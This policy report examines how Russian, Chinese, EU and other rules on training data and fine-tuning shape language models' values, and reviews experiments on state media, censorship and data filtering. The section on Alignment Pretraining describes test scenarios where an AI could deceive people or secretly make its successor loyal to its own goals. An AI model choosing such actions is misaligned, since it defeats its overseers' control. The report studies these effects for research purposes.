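The law takes effect in stages. Its main provisions have applied since 1 September 2026, as Bobrov (2026) confirmed in the government newspaper article *Закон для нейросети*. The government's power to reserve uses begins on 1 March 2027. Information systems that already contain a large model on that date have until 1 September 2032 to switch, if they process and store their data in Russia.

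### How officials plan to test a model's values

The law leaves it to the government to set the procedure for checking conformity, and the government had not issued one by the end of November 2026. That month, the ministry published draft decrees on the procedure and related matters for public comment. It wants the main provisions to take effect on 1 March 2027.

Under the draft, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would carry out the examination with federal funding. TV Rain, an independent Russian channel, found the text on the government's portal and described it in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). A developer would disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters, confirm that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the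 model through its programming interface. The institute would give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as evaluators.

A successful developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and send them to the security agencies for approval. A government commission would make the final decision, and the model would enter a public register, according to Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026).

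The examination is an output rule, because the institute does not need to see the model's training data. Fine-tuning the model or adding a filter would probably be the quickest way to pass. An open Chinese or American model could pass in the same way if a Russian company adapted it and met the conditions for national status.

The draft also calls for the test tasks to be updated and published no more than once a year. Publication lets outsiders see what the state considers a correct attitude, as far as the tasks reveal it. It also lets developers train on the questions, so a model might give approved answers to the published tasks but quite different answers when the same questions are reworded.

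A 2022 presidential decree lists the traditional values, which include patriotism, service to the fatherland, strong families, mercy, justice, collectivism and historical memory. Few developers would object to mercy, but historical memory is more open to interpretation. A question about it could be harmless, or the reference answer could require the model to accept the official account of the Soviet Union's part in the Second World War. The people who choose the reference answers will therefore have more influence than those who wrote the law.

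Companies can decline the test, but passing it would give them access to state support and public procurement, according to a report in the newspaper *Vedomosti* cited by BFM's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) when the plan first became public in August. That makes the test close to compulsory for a company that depends on government customers.

Russia has also begun to offer training text. At a conference on 26 November, Putin said that models must learn from domestic values and urged public authorities and scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more data for the models, according to Kommersant's *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026). The next day the digital development ministry announced that developers of sovereign and national models would gain access to state data, excluding personal data and legally protected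 secrets. They could also request data that the state's catalogues did not yet include, according to Prime's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей в России* (2026).

As in China, developers can turn down these offers, and much of the data may have nothing to do with politics. The offers would shape models' values mainly if the state digitised selectively, for instance by releasing patriotic literature first, and developers used what they received.

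### The European Union's rule on bias

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates training data more directly than anything in the Russian law. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or help to decide asylum claims. The data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must record where the data came from and how they prepared it. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

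Suppose a company trains a recruitment tool on 10,000 past applications for engineering jobs, 1,000 of them from women. If women now make up 30% of applicants, the data under-represent them, and the company would need to find more applications from women or give the existing ones more weight. But even a sample with the right proportions could teach the tool to reject women if past managers unfairly rejected them. The article therefore requires an examination for bias as well as representative data.

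The rule does shape values, because it obliges developers to keep some real-world patterns out of the system's decisions. It reflects a judgment that unequal hiring is wrong. The word "representative" also involves a choice, since data can represent past applicants, present applicants or everyone qualified to apply. Article 10 partly settles this by referring to the people the developer intends the system to be used on.

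Unlike a values test, the article concerns how a system treats people, and it does not list opinions that the system must hold or avoid. A developer could comply with a corpus full of attacks on the European Commission if such text were relevant to the system's purpose. The article also requires data to reflect the geographical setting where the system will operate, so a tool for Finnish hospitals may need Finnish patients' records. This requirement is meant to ensure accuracy rather than to favor domestic data, so foreign data that served the purpose equally well would be just as acceptable.

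Article 10 also covers much less than the public debate about chatbots might suggest. It does not apply to a general-purpose language model merely because people ask the model about politics, although the developer has other duties under the Act, including publishing a summary of the training data. If a company builds such a model into a recruitment tool, the tool becomes a high-risk system, but it is unclear how far Article 10 applies to a web-scale corpus that another company collected years earlier. Nobody could examine trillions of words for every bias that might affect hiring, so developers will probably concentrate on their own fine-tuning and test data.

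For most high-risk uses, developers assess their own compliance before they sell the system. National authorities can later demand full access to the training, validation and test data where their work requires it, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A European inspector could examine the dataset itself, while the Russian institute would work mainly from a model's answers. Anyone who disputes a finding of bias can cite discrimination law in court, but it is much less clear what evidence would settle whether a chatbot shows enough respect for collectivism.

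Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Claims about how the article works in practice are therefore still largely predictions.

### Paying for local text

A government that wants more local text in language models can pay for it. In December 2023, Singapore announced a S$70 million programme to develop models for Southeast Asia. AI Singapore, a publicly funded research programme, builds the SEA-LION models, which cover languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Tamil and Khmer. AI Singapore says that Southeast Asian languages made up about 13% of the first version's training text, compared with about 0.5% for Llama 2, an American model from Meta. AI Singapore's staff chose the mix, and no law requires other developers in Singapore to copy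 it.

For later SEA-LION models, the team took foreign open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and continued pretraining them on Southeast Asian text. This is cheaper than building a model from scratch, and Singapore has improved how the models handle the region's languages, but a foreign company chose most of each finished model's training text.

Norway's National Library has digitised a large part of the country's published books and newspapers. Its open collection for training models, the Norwegian Colossal Corpus, includes older books, newspapers, parliamentary records and pages from public bodies' websites. Official documents are easy to include because they carry few copyright restrictions. An open national corpus can therefore contain a large share of government text even when nobody intends it to promote the government's views.

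In a 2024 project called Mímir, the library and several universities also trained Norwegian models with and without copyrighted works and compared their performance on a range of tasks. Books and newspapers together tended to improve performance, whereas fiction seemed to reduce it. A developer who cared only about those scores would leave out fiction, but a library that wanted models to know Norwegian culture might keep it.

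Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, Switzerland's public model. Its corpus covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which only some tens of thousands of people speak, and about 40% of the text is not in English. The researchers decided what to include and published the means to reconstruct the corpus. They addressed Swiss values separately, in post-training, using a short public charter on how the model should handle contested questions, which draws on ideas such as neutrality and consensus.

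In all three countries, researchers or librarians made most of the detailed choices, within limits set by copyright law and public budgets. A minister could still influence those choices through appointments or funding. The main protection is publishing the corpus, so that critics can search it and complain about what they find. A slanted publicly funded corpus would also reach fewer people than a mandate would, because developers can choose not to use it.

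### Representation, foreign values and security

Under-representation in training text is the least disputed reason governments give. A model trained on little Khmer will write it badly and may lack information about Cambodia, whatever its political slant. Governments can fix this just by paying for more Khmer text. A rule excluding foreign text would raise Khmer's share of the training data without adding any Khmer, and the model would lose useful information from other languages.

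However, more local text does not necessarily mean more local opinion. In languages such as Uyghur and Turkmen, where Li and colleagues found state media prominent, adding whatever text exists could give the government's views more weight. To represent the speakers, a programme would need to look for independent sources, such as books, exile newspapers or interviews, which some governments would never pay for.

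In 2024 the Russian prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, said that the Russian GigaChat and the American ChatGPT had different worldviews and "a different understanding of good and evil". Putin argued in his November speech that a model trained on foreign values passes them unnoticed to millions of users, and said that scientific work in 2026 had confirmed this fear, as Telyashev (2026) reported for the state broadcaster in *Путин предупредил об угрозе навязывания чужих ценностей через нейросети*.

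This worry is reasonable. Developers in a few countries make choices that affect users everywhere, and a Norwegian or a Singaporean may dislike that as much as a Russian does. But the Russian law addresses it poorly. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that almost all the major Russian models are based on foreign ones, and national status explicitly allows this. If pretraining on foreign text instils foreign values, a national model may begin with them, and the Russian developer can only try to change or hide them afterwards.

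Russians disagree about religion, family and the war in Ukraine, so a test of domestic values with one set of reference answers would class some Russians' views as foreign. *Sovereign Intelligence*, an article from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, calls Russian AI policy a means of imposing state ideology. The centre is based in a country at war with Russia and has strong reason to think the worst, but the security agencies' role in approving models gives the charge some support.

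Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, argues that the real motive is security. In Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security Logic* (2026), she traces the March draft to a doctrine that Russian leaders developed after the mass protests of 2011 and 2012. The threats listed in the 2014 military doctrine included information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", and officers writing in the defence ministry's journal have since called the shaping of values a battlefield.

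Her sources show that this way of thinking is common in the Russian military, but they don't show that it guided the officials who drafted the AI bill. She also wrote in May, before the government dropped the data rule. If the state had seen foreign training text as a military threat, it probably wouldn't have given in so quickly to companies' complaints about cost. Security seems a better explanation for the parts that remained, such as Russian-owned data centres and approval by the security agencies.

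Dependence on foreign suppliers is a stronger security argument, and it has little to do with values. A foreign company can withdraw its service, raise its price or read the questions officials enter. Domestic servers and an open-weight model the government can run itself address most of these risks, whatever text the model was trained on. An expert quoted in BFM's *Эксперт о новых правилах развития ИИ в РФ* (2026) warned that the ministry's new procedures could add bureaucratic obstacles that slow the development of Russian models, which would give users more reason to prefer foreign ones.

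## Does changing the pretraining text change a model's values?

Experiments show that changing the text a model learns from can change the opinions it expresses. In the most direct test, training Llama 2 on about three million tokens of news scripted by the Chinese government made it noticeably more favourable to that government. Removing text can prevent a model from learning about a subject, but there is less evidence that it changes the model's opinions. No one appears to have published a test of a model trained from scratch under a government's actual rules.

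### Training Llama 2 on scripted news

Waight and colleagues ran the Llama 2 test on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, which Meta released in 2023. They chose it partly because Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. They continued its pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents, which gave them three different models:

- **Scripted news:** newspaper articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body had probably told newspapers to print.
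- **Unscripted news:** other articles from state-controlled media, with similar topics, dates and lengths.
- **General web text:** pages from CulturaX, a cleaned web corpus, without those that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

The unscripted news is the most useful comparison. If the model became more favorable to the government only because it was trained on more Chinese political news, scripted and unscripted news should have had the same effect.

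Each model was trained on 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens over 1,000 steps. The team saved a copy every 100 steps and fine-tuned each copy on the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English, so that it could answer questions. They then asked every copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original Llama 2, which had received the same fine-tuning but no extra Chinese text, and picked the answer more favourable to China.

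A score of 50% would mean no difference, and the maximum is 100%. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, a tenth of the text, the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, which is more than half of the largest possible increase. Unscripted news and general web text also raised favourability, but by less.

This score shows how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The team therefore had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as well, and scripted news again had the largest effect. The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after all 64,000 examples show that the change could go well beyond tone:

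| Extra training text | Gist of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | China is autocratic, with power concentrated in the central government. |
| General web text | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party. |
| Unscripted news | China is not autocratic. It is a socialist state with a hybrid system. |
| Scripted news | China is not autocratic. It is a democratic country. |

The results were less consistent on other questions. When the team asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the original model answered that they were "to a certain extent". The model trained on unscripted news answered that they were fair, but added that the government might influence the results and had to approve candidates. The model trained on general web text gave a more favourable answer than the one trained on unscripted news, and described China's electoral system as multi-party, which is misleading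 at best. Ordinary Chinese web text can evidently make a model more favourable to the government too, perhaps because censors have already removed much of the criticism.

The scripted news also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean. In that order, they share fewer and fewer tokens with simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. English answers shifted too. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the model had not just become more positive about everything.

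The team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model with eight billion parameters, and reached the same conclusions. When they translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese, the scripted news had a weaker effect, which suggests that the choice of post-training matters.

The 80% figure isn't a reliable estimate for commercial models, for several reasons. To save computing power, the team used a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whereas ordinary pretraining adjusts every parameter. They matched the two kinds of news only by broad topics such as local politics, so the scripted articles may still have covered different events. Most importantly, the model was trained on the scripted news after all its other pretraining data, and later data tends to influence models more. Waight and colleagues present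 the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and acknowledge that they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

### Learning from a censored encyclopedia

China's standards mostly tell developers to remove text, which may affect a model differently from adding it. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) studied the effects of censored text before chatbots became popular. It compared Chinese Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia whose staff review every edit before publication. Baidu Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a similar entry, the site returned an error.

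They used word embeddings, a technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, in this case 300 of them. Software calculates the numbers from the words that appear nearby, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. To see how favourably a corpus treats a word t, one can take a set A of positive words and a set B of negative ones, and calculate:

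s(t, A, B) = average cos(t, a) − average cos(t, b)

Here a is each word in A and b is each word in B. If "democracy" is closer to "stability" than to "chaos", its score is positive.

Yang and Roberts first used words for stability and prosperity as the positive set and words for chaos and decline as the negative set, because Chinese propaganda often makes this contrast. Words related to democracy scored 0.50 standard deviations lower in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones. Words related to freedom scored 0.62 lower and those related to protests and petitions 0.66 lower, while words for the Communist Party scored 1.05 higher. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.5 medium and one of 0.8 large. When they used a general list of positive and negative words instead, Yang and Roberts still found the difference for democracy but not the one for freedom.

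The choice of embeddings also affected a practical task. Yang and Roberts trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines but different embeddings. One headline reported that Taiwan's president hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The program using Wikipedia embeddings labelled it positive, as a human had, but the one using Baidu Baike embeddings labelled it negative. Overall accuracy was almost the same with either set, so a developer checking only accuracy would have missed the political difference. However, the gap between the two versions on headlines about freedom was much smaller in the most accurate type of program than in the simplest.

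Yang and Roberts expected dissidents to be associated with negative words in Baidu Baike, but found this with only one of their two word lists. They suggest that the encyclopedia contained too little about these people to create a strong association. Two-thirds of the 18 figures they checked had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Baidu Baike was 16 times larger. Rules that exclude text about dissidents may therefore teach a model little about them, rather than make it hostile to them.

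Yang and Roberts could not separate censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who chose to write for them. Baidu Baike's content reflects both deletion and its sourcing rules, which allowed only government media on sensitive subjects.

### Removing knowledge and removing opinions

Research on biological weapons provides a cleaner test of deletion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This filter, much like the keyword libraries in China's standards, removed 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. They replaced what was removed so that all the models were trained on the same amount of text.

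The filtered model did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of this knowledge, in which it had to judge each possible answer separately. Its general abilities did not noticeably decline. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Even after 10,000 steps, it still did worse than the unfiltered model. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

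Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly undid the effects of circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of unwanted subjects. These results suggest that a government could make a model lastingly ignorant of an event if developers removed nearly all text about it.

The filtered model could still answer questions using a relevant passage that the researchers put in the prompt. Similarly, a model that had never read about a massacre could probably discuss it if a user pasted in a newspaper article or the model had access to an uncensored search engine.

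The team also tried to replace knowledge with falsehoods by having another model rewrite the biology documents with errors and adding the results late in training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often increased the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect their errors were too inconsistent to produce a coherent false belief. A government that repeats the same account in thousands of articles might do better.

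Filtering might not work as well against an opinion. O'Brien and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues, who trained models on text filtered for toxic content. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues also found in their own tests that such filtering did not consistently make a model harder to retrain for harmful behaviour. They suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a general tendency does not depend on any particular set of facts.

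This distinction makes sense for politics. The number of people killed at a particular protest may appear in only a few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can only guess. But a model can learn a favourable attitude to protest from articles about Gandhi, the American civil rights movement or the Polish trade union Solidarity. To remove that attitude, a developer would have to delete much of what has been written about modern history. Missing facts can still influence a model's opinions indirectly, since a model that hasn't learned about a government's crimes is less likely to criticise it.

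### Adding text to a full training run

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch to test the effects of both deleting and adding text about how AI systems behave. They asked whether a model trained on many stories about AIs deceiving people or seizing power becomes more likely to choose such actions itself. A tendency to act this way is not a political opinion, but it is more like one than knowledge of biology is.

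The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, discarding 9.3% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, or 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs choosing harmful actions, and the other's showed AIs considering such actions and rejecting them. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

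The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model had to design its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The team had written synthetic documents to match only the first of the two groups of scenarios.

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
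|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of harmful AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Deleting documents changed the models' choices here, so filtering can influence a tendency. But adding 1% of favourable text worked far better than removing over 9% of the documents. A government with a similar aim might achieve more with rules that require certain text than with exclusion rules like China's.

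The added stories of harmful AIs had a surprisingly small effect, possibly because the web already contains so many. If political text works the same way, state media would have the largest effect on a model that had been trained on little of it, such as Llama 2.

The differences partly remained after post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same fine-tuning, followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. With instructions in the system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

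The model trained on extra stories of harmful AIs ended up choosing harmful actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. An inclusion rule could therefore fail or backfire if a developer's later training pushed in the opposite direction.

Ordinary propaganda would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers produced about 2,800 documents of each kind for every scenario in the first group, so the extra text matched the test unusually closely. The much lower rate in the other scenarios shows that the model had learned more than a set of answers, but those scenarios were still about AI safety. The documents also described how AI assistants behave, the role the model played in the test. A newspaper article praising a president doesn't describe how an AI should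 answer questions about him. A government could close that gap by commissioning stories about AI assistants that defend official history, though nothing in the Chinese standards calls for them.

The experiment also used one training run per model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary by chance. The models were small by commercial standards, and their post-training did not include some methods that large developers now use.

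### Models that have read only old books

Historians and computer scientists who want models without modern knowledge have made the most extreme changes to training corpora. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. Training went through the corpus about two and a half times.

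Other teams have built similar models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, and it describes Ranke-4B as a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931.

Choosing text by date clearly affects which facts these models learn. Luo and colleagues measured the probability TypewriterLM assigned to descriptions of historical events. The probabilities fell around the model's cutoff date and stayed lower afterwards, while a modern model showed no such drop. When asked directly about events after 1913, TypewriterLM showed correct knowledge of fewer than 1% of them. But its best version also gave a fully correct answer for only 6% of earlier events, so some of its failures on later events reflect its general weakness rather than the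 cutoff.

Training on old text also affects a model's style. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters trained on books from 1880 to 1914. It imitated the prose of the period much better than a modern model did, although its passages were less coherent. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in old-fashioned English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern Chinese model, fell from 66% to 54%.

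A model that had read only Victorian and Edwardian books would probably not have modern views on empire or women's suffrage. Luo and colleagues warn that TypewriterLM may produce offensive content, but they did not measure its values systematically. These models are therefore good evidence that a corpus limits knowledge and shapes language, but only suggestive evidence that it shapes opinions.

TypewriterLM also shows how hard it is to enforce a strict rule about sources. Information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into the model because some journals in the corpus carried the date of their first issue, so later volumes passed the filter. A political filter that relies on labels could make a similar mistake, for example by approving a newspaper's archive because of the paper's current owner.

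Post-training can reintroduce values that were excluded from the pretraining data. Developers commonly use modern models, whose outputs reflect modern assumptions, to write example answers or judge responses. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid this by building answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". They still used modern models to select some of the examples and write questions for them, and they note that leaked modern values would be difficult to detect. A country that excluded foreign text from pretraining would face the same problem if its developers then fine-tuned their models on answers from ChatGPT.

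### How much text does it take?

The experiments used very different amounts of text. The table compares these amounts with the 400 billion tokens of forbidden text that could remain in a ten-trillion-token corpus under China's 4% limit. The share for scripted news assumes that Llama 2's original corpus contained about two trillion tokens.

| Text | Tokens | Share of pretraining text | When the model read it |
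|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted news, first 6,400 examples | Up to 3.3 million | Under 0.0002% | After everything else |
| Scripted news, all 64,000 examples | Up to 33 million | Under 0.002% | After everything else |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs, late version | 500 million | 0.09% | In the last 1 billion tokens |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs, main version | 5.5 billion | 1% | Throughout |
| Forbidden text under China's standard | Up to 400 billion | Up to 4% | Wherever the developer puts it |

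On these figures, a corpus that just passes China's inspection could contain over 70 times as much forbidden text as Tice and colleagues added in their main experiment, and that text could make up four times as large a share of the corpus. Much of it would not be political, and the political part would not all express the same views, so the figures don't imply that a Chinese model could absorb dissident opinions four times as strongly.

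If one failing document in 40 criticised the government, those documents would make up 0.1% of the corpus, or ten billion tokens. That is about the same share as in the late version of the AI experiment, but 20 times as many tokens. Tice and colleagues point out that it is still an open question whether the share or the absolute amount matters more. If the absolute amount matters, the text that escapes the filters could have a noticeable influence even in a very large corpus.

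In the Llama 2 experiment, all 64 examples in each batch came from the same source, so every parameter update pushed the model towards scripted news. A web corpus mixes such text with everything else, which makes the comparison harder still. Waight and colleagues traced about 1.6% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX to state-coordinated media, or roughly one document in a batch of 64. The other 63 would also affect the update, and some might describe the same politicians quite differently.

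Later training can also overwrite the effects of earlier training. After a model trains on an article halfway through pretraining, trillions more tokens may change the same parameters. Only a short round of fine-tuning followed the scripted news. For these reasons, 6,400 examples scattered through Llama 2's original corpus would probably have had a much smaller effect, possibly too small to measure.

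Tice and colleagues tested whether timing matters. In one version of the experiment, they left the synthetic stories out of the main training and added 500 million tokens of them at the end, mixed equally with other text. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such stories throughout. Adding the stories late had almost the same effect with a tenth as much text. Before post-training, the late stories had the larger effect.

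A rule that sets only a minimum share for approved text would therefore leave the developer a lot of control over how much that text affects the model. A company that wanted to please the government could save the approved text for the end of training, while a reluctant one could use it early and follow it with foreign journalism. China's rule on mixing foreign and domestic text limits this only slightly, because developers could still finish with domestic text alone.

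### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests a government's rule as a developer would have to apply it. Waight et al. used real state media but added it to a finished base model. Tice et al. and O'Brien et al. trained models from scratch, but neither studied political censorship. Yang and Roberts compared real censored and uncensored text, but with a much simpler technology.

A direct test would start with a large, uncensored collection of Chinese and foreign text. Researchers would train one model on an ordinary selection from it and another on the same amount of text, filtered as China's standard requires. They could train a third on the filtered text plus a fixed share of state media, to separate the effect of removing text from the effect of adding it. All three models would need identical post-training, and the researchers would have to repeat each run to measure chance variation.

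They could then compare how favourable the models are towards the government, what they refuse to answer or leave out, and what they know about censored events, in both Chinese and English. Testing the models before and after post-training would show which differences came from the corpus and which of those lasted.

A well-funded research group could manage the cost. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours, which a few hundred chips could complete in days. Getting the rule right would be harder, because companies don't usually publish their keyword lists. Researchers would have to make their own, and a strict list might produce a very different model from a lenient one.

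## What do post-training requirements add, and do their effects last?

Post-training requirements let a government influence how a model answers particular questions, which is hard to do through the corpus. China's standards set rules for the people who write example answers, the subjects the examples should cover and how each one is checked. Experiments show that fine-tuning can quickly change the opinions a model expresses. But anyone who has the model's parameters can retrain it, as an American company did with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

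### Rules for the people who write the answers

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654 covers the corpus and also annotators, the people who write, label or rate example answers (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Section 4.3 requires companies to train annotators in the relevant laws, the rules of their task and ways to check that content is safe. Annotators must pass an exam before they start work, and companies must retrain and re-examine them periodically. Nobody may both annotate and review in the same task.

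The standard requires separate rules for "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to perform tasks, and "safety" annotation, which makes its answers safer. The safety rules should cover all 31 risks in Appendix A, including political ones. A company could therefore put examples about bomb-making and Taiwanese independence in the same dataset.

Each safety item needs approval from at least one reviewer. For functional data, staff only have to check a sample from each batch. They redo the batch if they find inaccurate content and discard it if the content is illegal or unhealthy. The check on safety items is far stricter than the one on the pretraining corpus, where up to 4% of items may fail. Reviewing every safety item is practical because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, for example 50,000 answers rather than ten billion web pages.

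Section 5.1 requires developers to treat the safety of a model's unfiltered output as one of the main measures of quality during training. It suggests, but does not require, two ways to improve that safety. A developer can collect questions that tend to provoke risky answers, use them to optimise the model and retest it after each update. It can also fine-tune the model on its annotators' safety examples. If problems appear once the service is running, the developer must deal with them promptly and improve the model through targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other methods.

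A companion standard, GB/T 45674, covers annotation in more detail. CSET had found no public copy of the final version by October 2025, so it translated the April 2024 draft, *Cybersecurity Technology – Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications*. Under the draft, safety annotation should make up at least 30% of the fine-tuning data. If counted by example, a developer with 70,000 functional examples would need at least 30,000 safety examples. The draft sets no separate share for politics, so most of the safety examples could concern violence, discrimination or privacy.

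The draft also covers "comparison data", which annotators create by ranking several answers to a question or marking good and bad ones. Reviewers check the annotators' work, arbitrators settle disagreements and supervisors oversee the whole process. The draft recommends that companies use Chinese annotation platforms and requires any automatic tools to comply with Chinese law.

The requirements leave much of the content to the companies. Each company writes its own annotation rules, which must include instructions and examples for safe responses, so two companies could teach their models rather different answers about the Cultural Revolution. Even so, these requirements go much further than the American procurement guidance, which only lets agencies ask vendors about their post-training.

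### From a value to a training example

Values such as patriotism and harmony are too abstract to train a model on directly, so a developer has to turn them into questions and answers. *C-VARC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. Its Chinese Value Rule Corpus contains 257,609 short rules, each combining an action with a judgement, sorted under the 12 core socialist values and 50 narrower ones. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, which helped draft GB/T 45654, but the standard doesn't require companies to use the corpus.

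About a quarter of the rules came from two English-language collections of everyday moral norms. A Qwen model extracted the rest from Chinese sources, including websites, an encyclopedia and the *People's Daily*. Human reviewers then checked 36,000 rules, deleted those unrelated to the values and rewrote those that conflicted with them. In an example from the reviewers' instructions, "Proposing your ideas about compensating surrogate mothers is a good thing" is corrected to "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles."

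To turn such a rule into training data, Wu and colleagues gave it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a value and a type of situation, such as a request for advice, and had the model write a question. A hypothetical question for the surrogacy rule might come from a woman who can't carry a child and wonders whether to pay a surrogate. The researchers then had DeepSeek answer the question without seeing the rule. A suitable answer would advise the woman against surrogacy and perhaps suggest adoption. A developer who also wanted comparison data would add a worse answer, such as one that helps her choose a surrogacy agency.

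DeepSeek wrote the answers without the rule, so the rule determined the subject but the values came from DeepSeek. In a small test, the researchers also supplied the rule at the answering stage. The trained model's score barely changed, at 84.6% instead of 84.9%, perhaps because DeepSeek's answers already agreed with most of the rules. An American model might give the woman quite different advice, so a government that wants particular answers has good reason to care which person or model writes them.

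Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on 5,000 of these questions and answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on 5,000 examples for which DeepSeek had received a value but no specific rule. On CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement, using the rules raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3 from 83% to 86% and of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 53% to 66%.

Training Qwen3 to reproduce the rules was less effective. On average, its score rose only 1.5 points above the original model's 81.5%, and in one of three runs it didn't rise at all. A state would probably gain more from training models on realistic questions and answers than from making them memorise slogans.

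These gains concern morality in general, and politics may be harder. In a separate test, the researchers asked seven existing models to choose between an action that followed one of the Chinese rules, an action that followed a contrasting rule from the English collections, and a distractor. On questions about drugs, the models chose the Chinese rule 99.6% of the time. The political rules were about communism, for example that young people should pursue communist ideals. DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen followed them in 80 to 86% of cases, but the four American models did so in 25 to 47%. A developer that starts from a foreign model may have the most to change on the subjects that matter most to the government.

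### Which stage sets a model's opinions?

To find out when opinions change during post-training, Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, and tested copies saved during training. They fine-tuned each model on two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of the relevant examples in it were neutral. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers written by a language model, and 67% of the relevant examples supported the position in question.

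The models' answers soon resembled their fine-tuning examples. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of giving a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and that probability was near its peak after 9% of training. Alpaca hardly affected neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Both datasets were designed to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration. A 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues, cited by Bhatia and colleagues, reports that fine-tuning is also the main source of the safety properties of Google's Gemini models.

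The Chinese standard reserves its strictest review for safety examples, which may be a weakness. Functional examples can also change a model's opinions, and a spot check for errors and illegal content would probably miss a mild slant.

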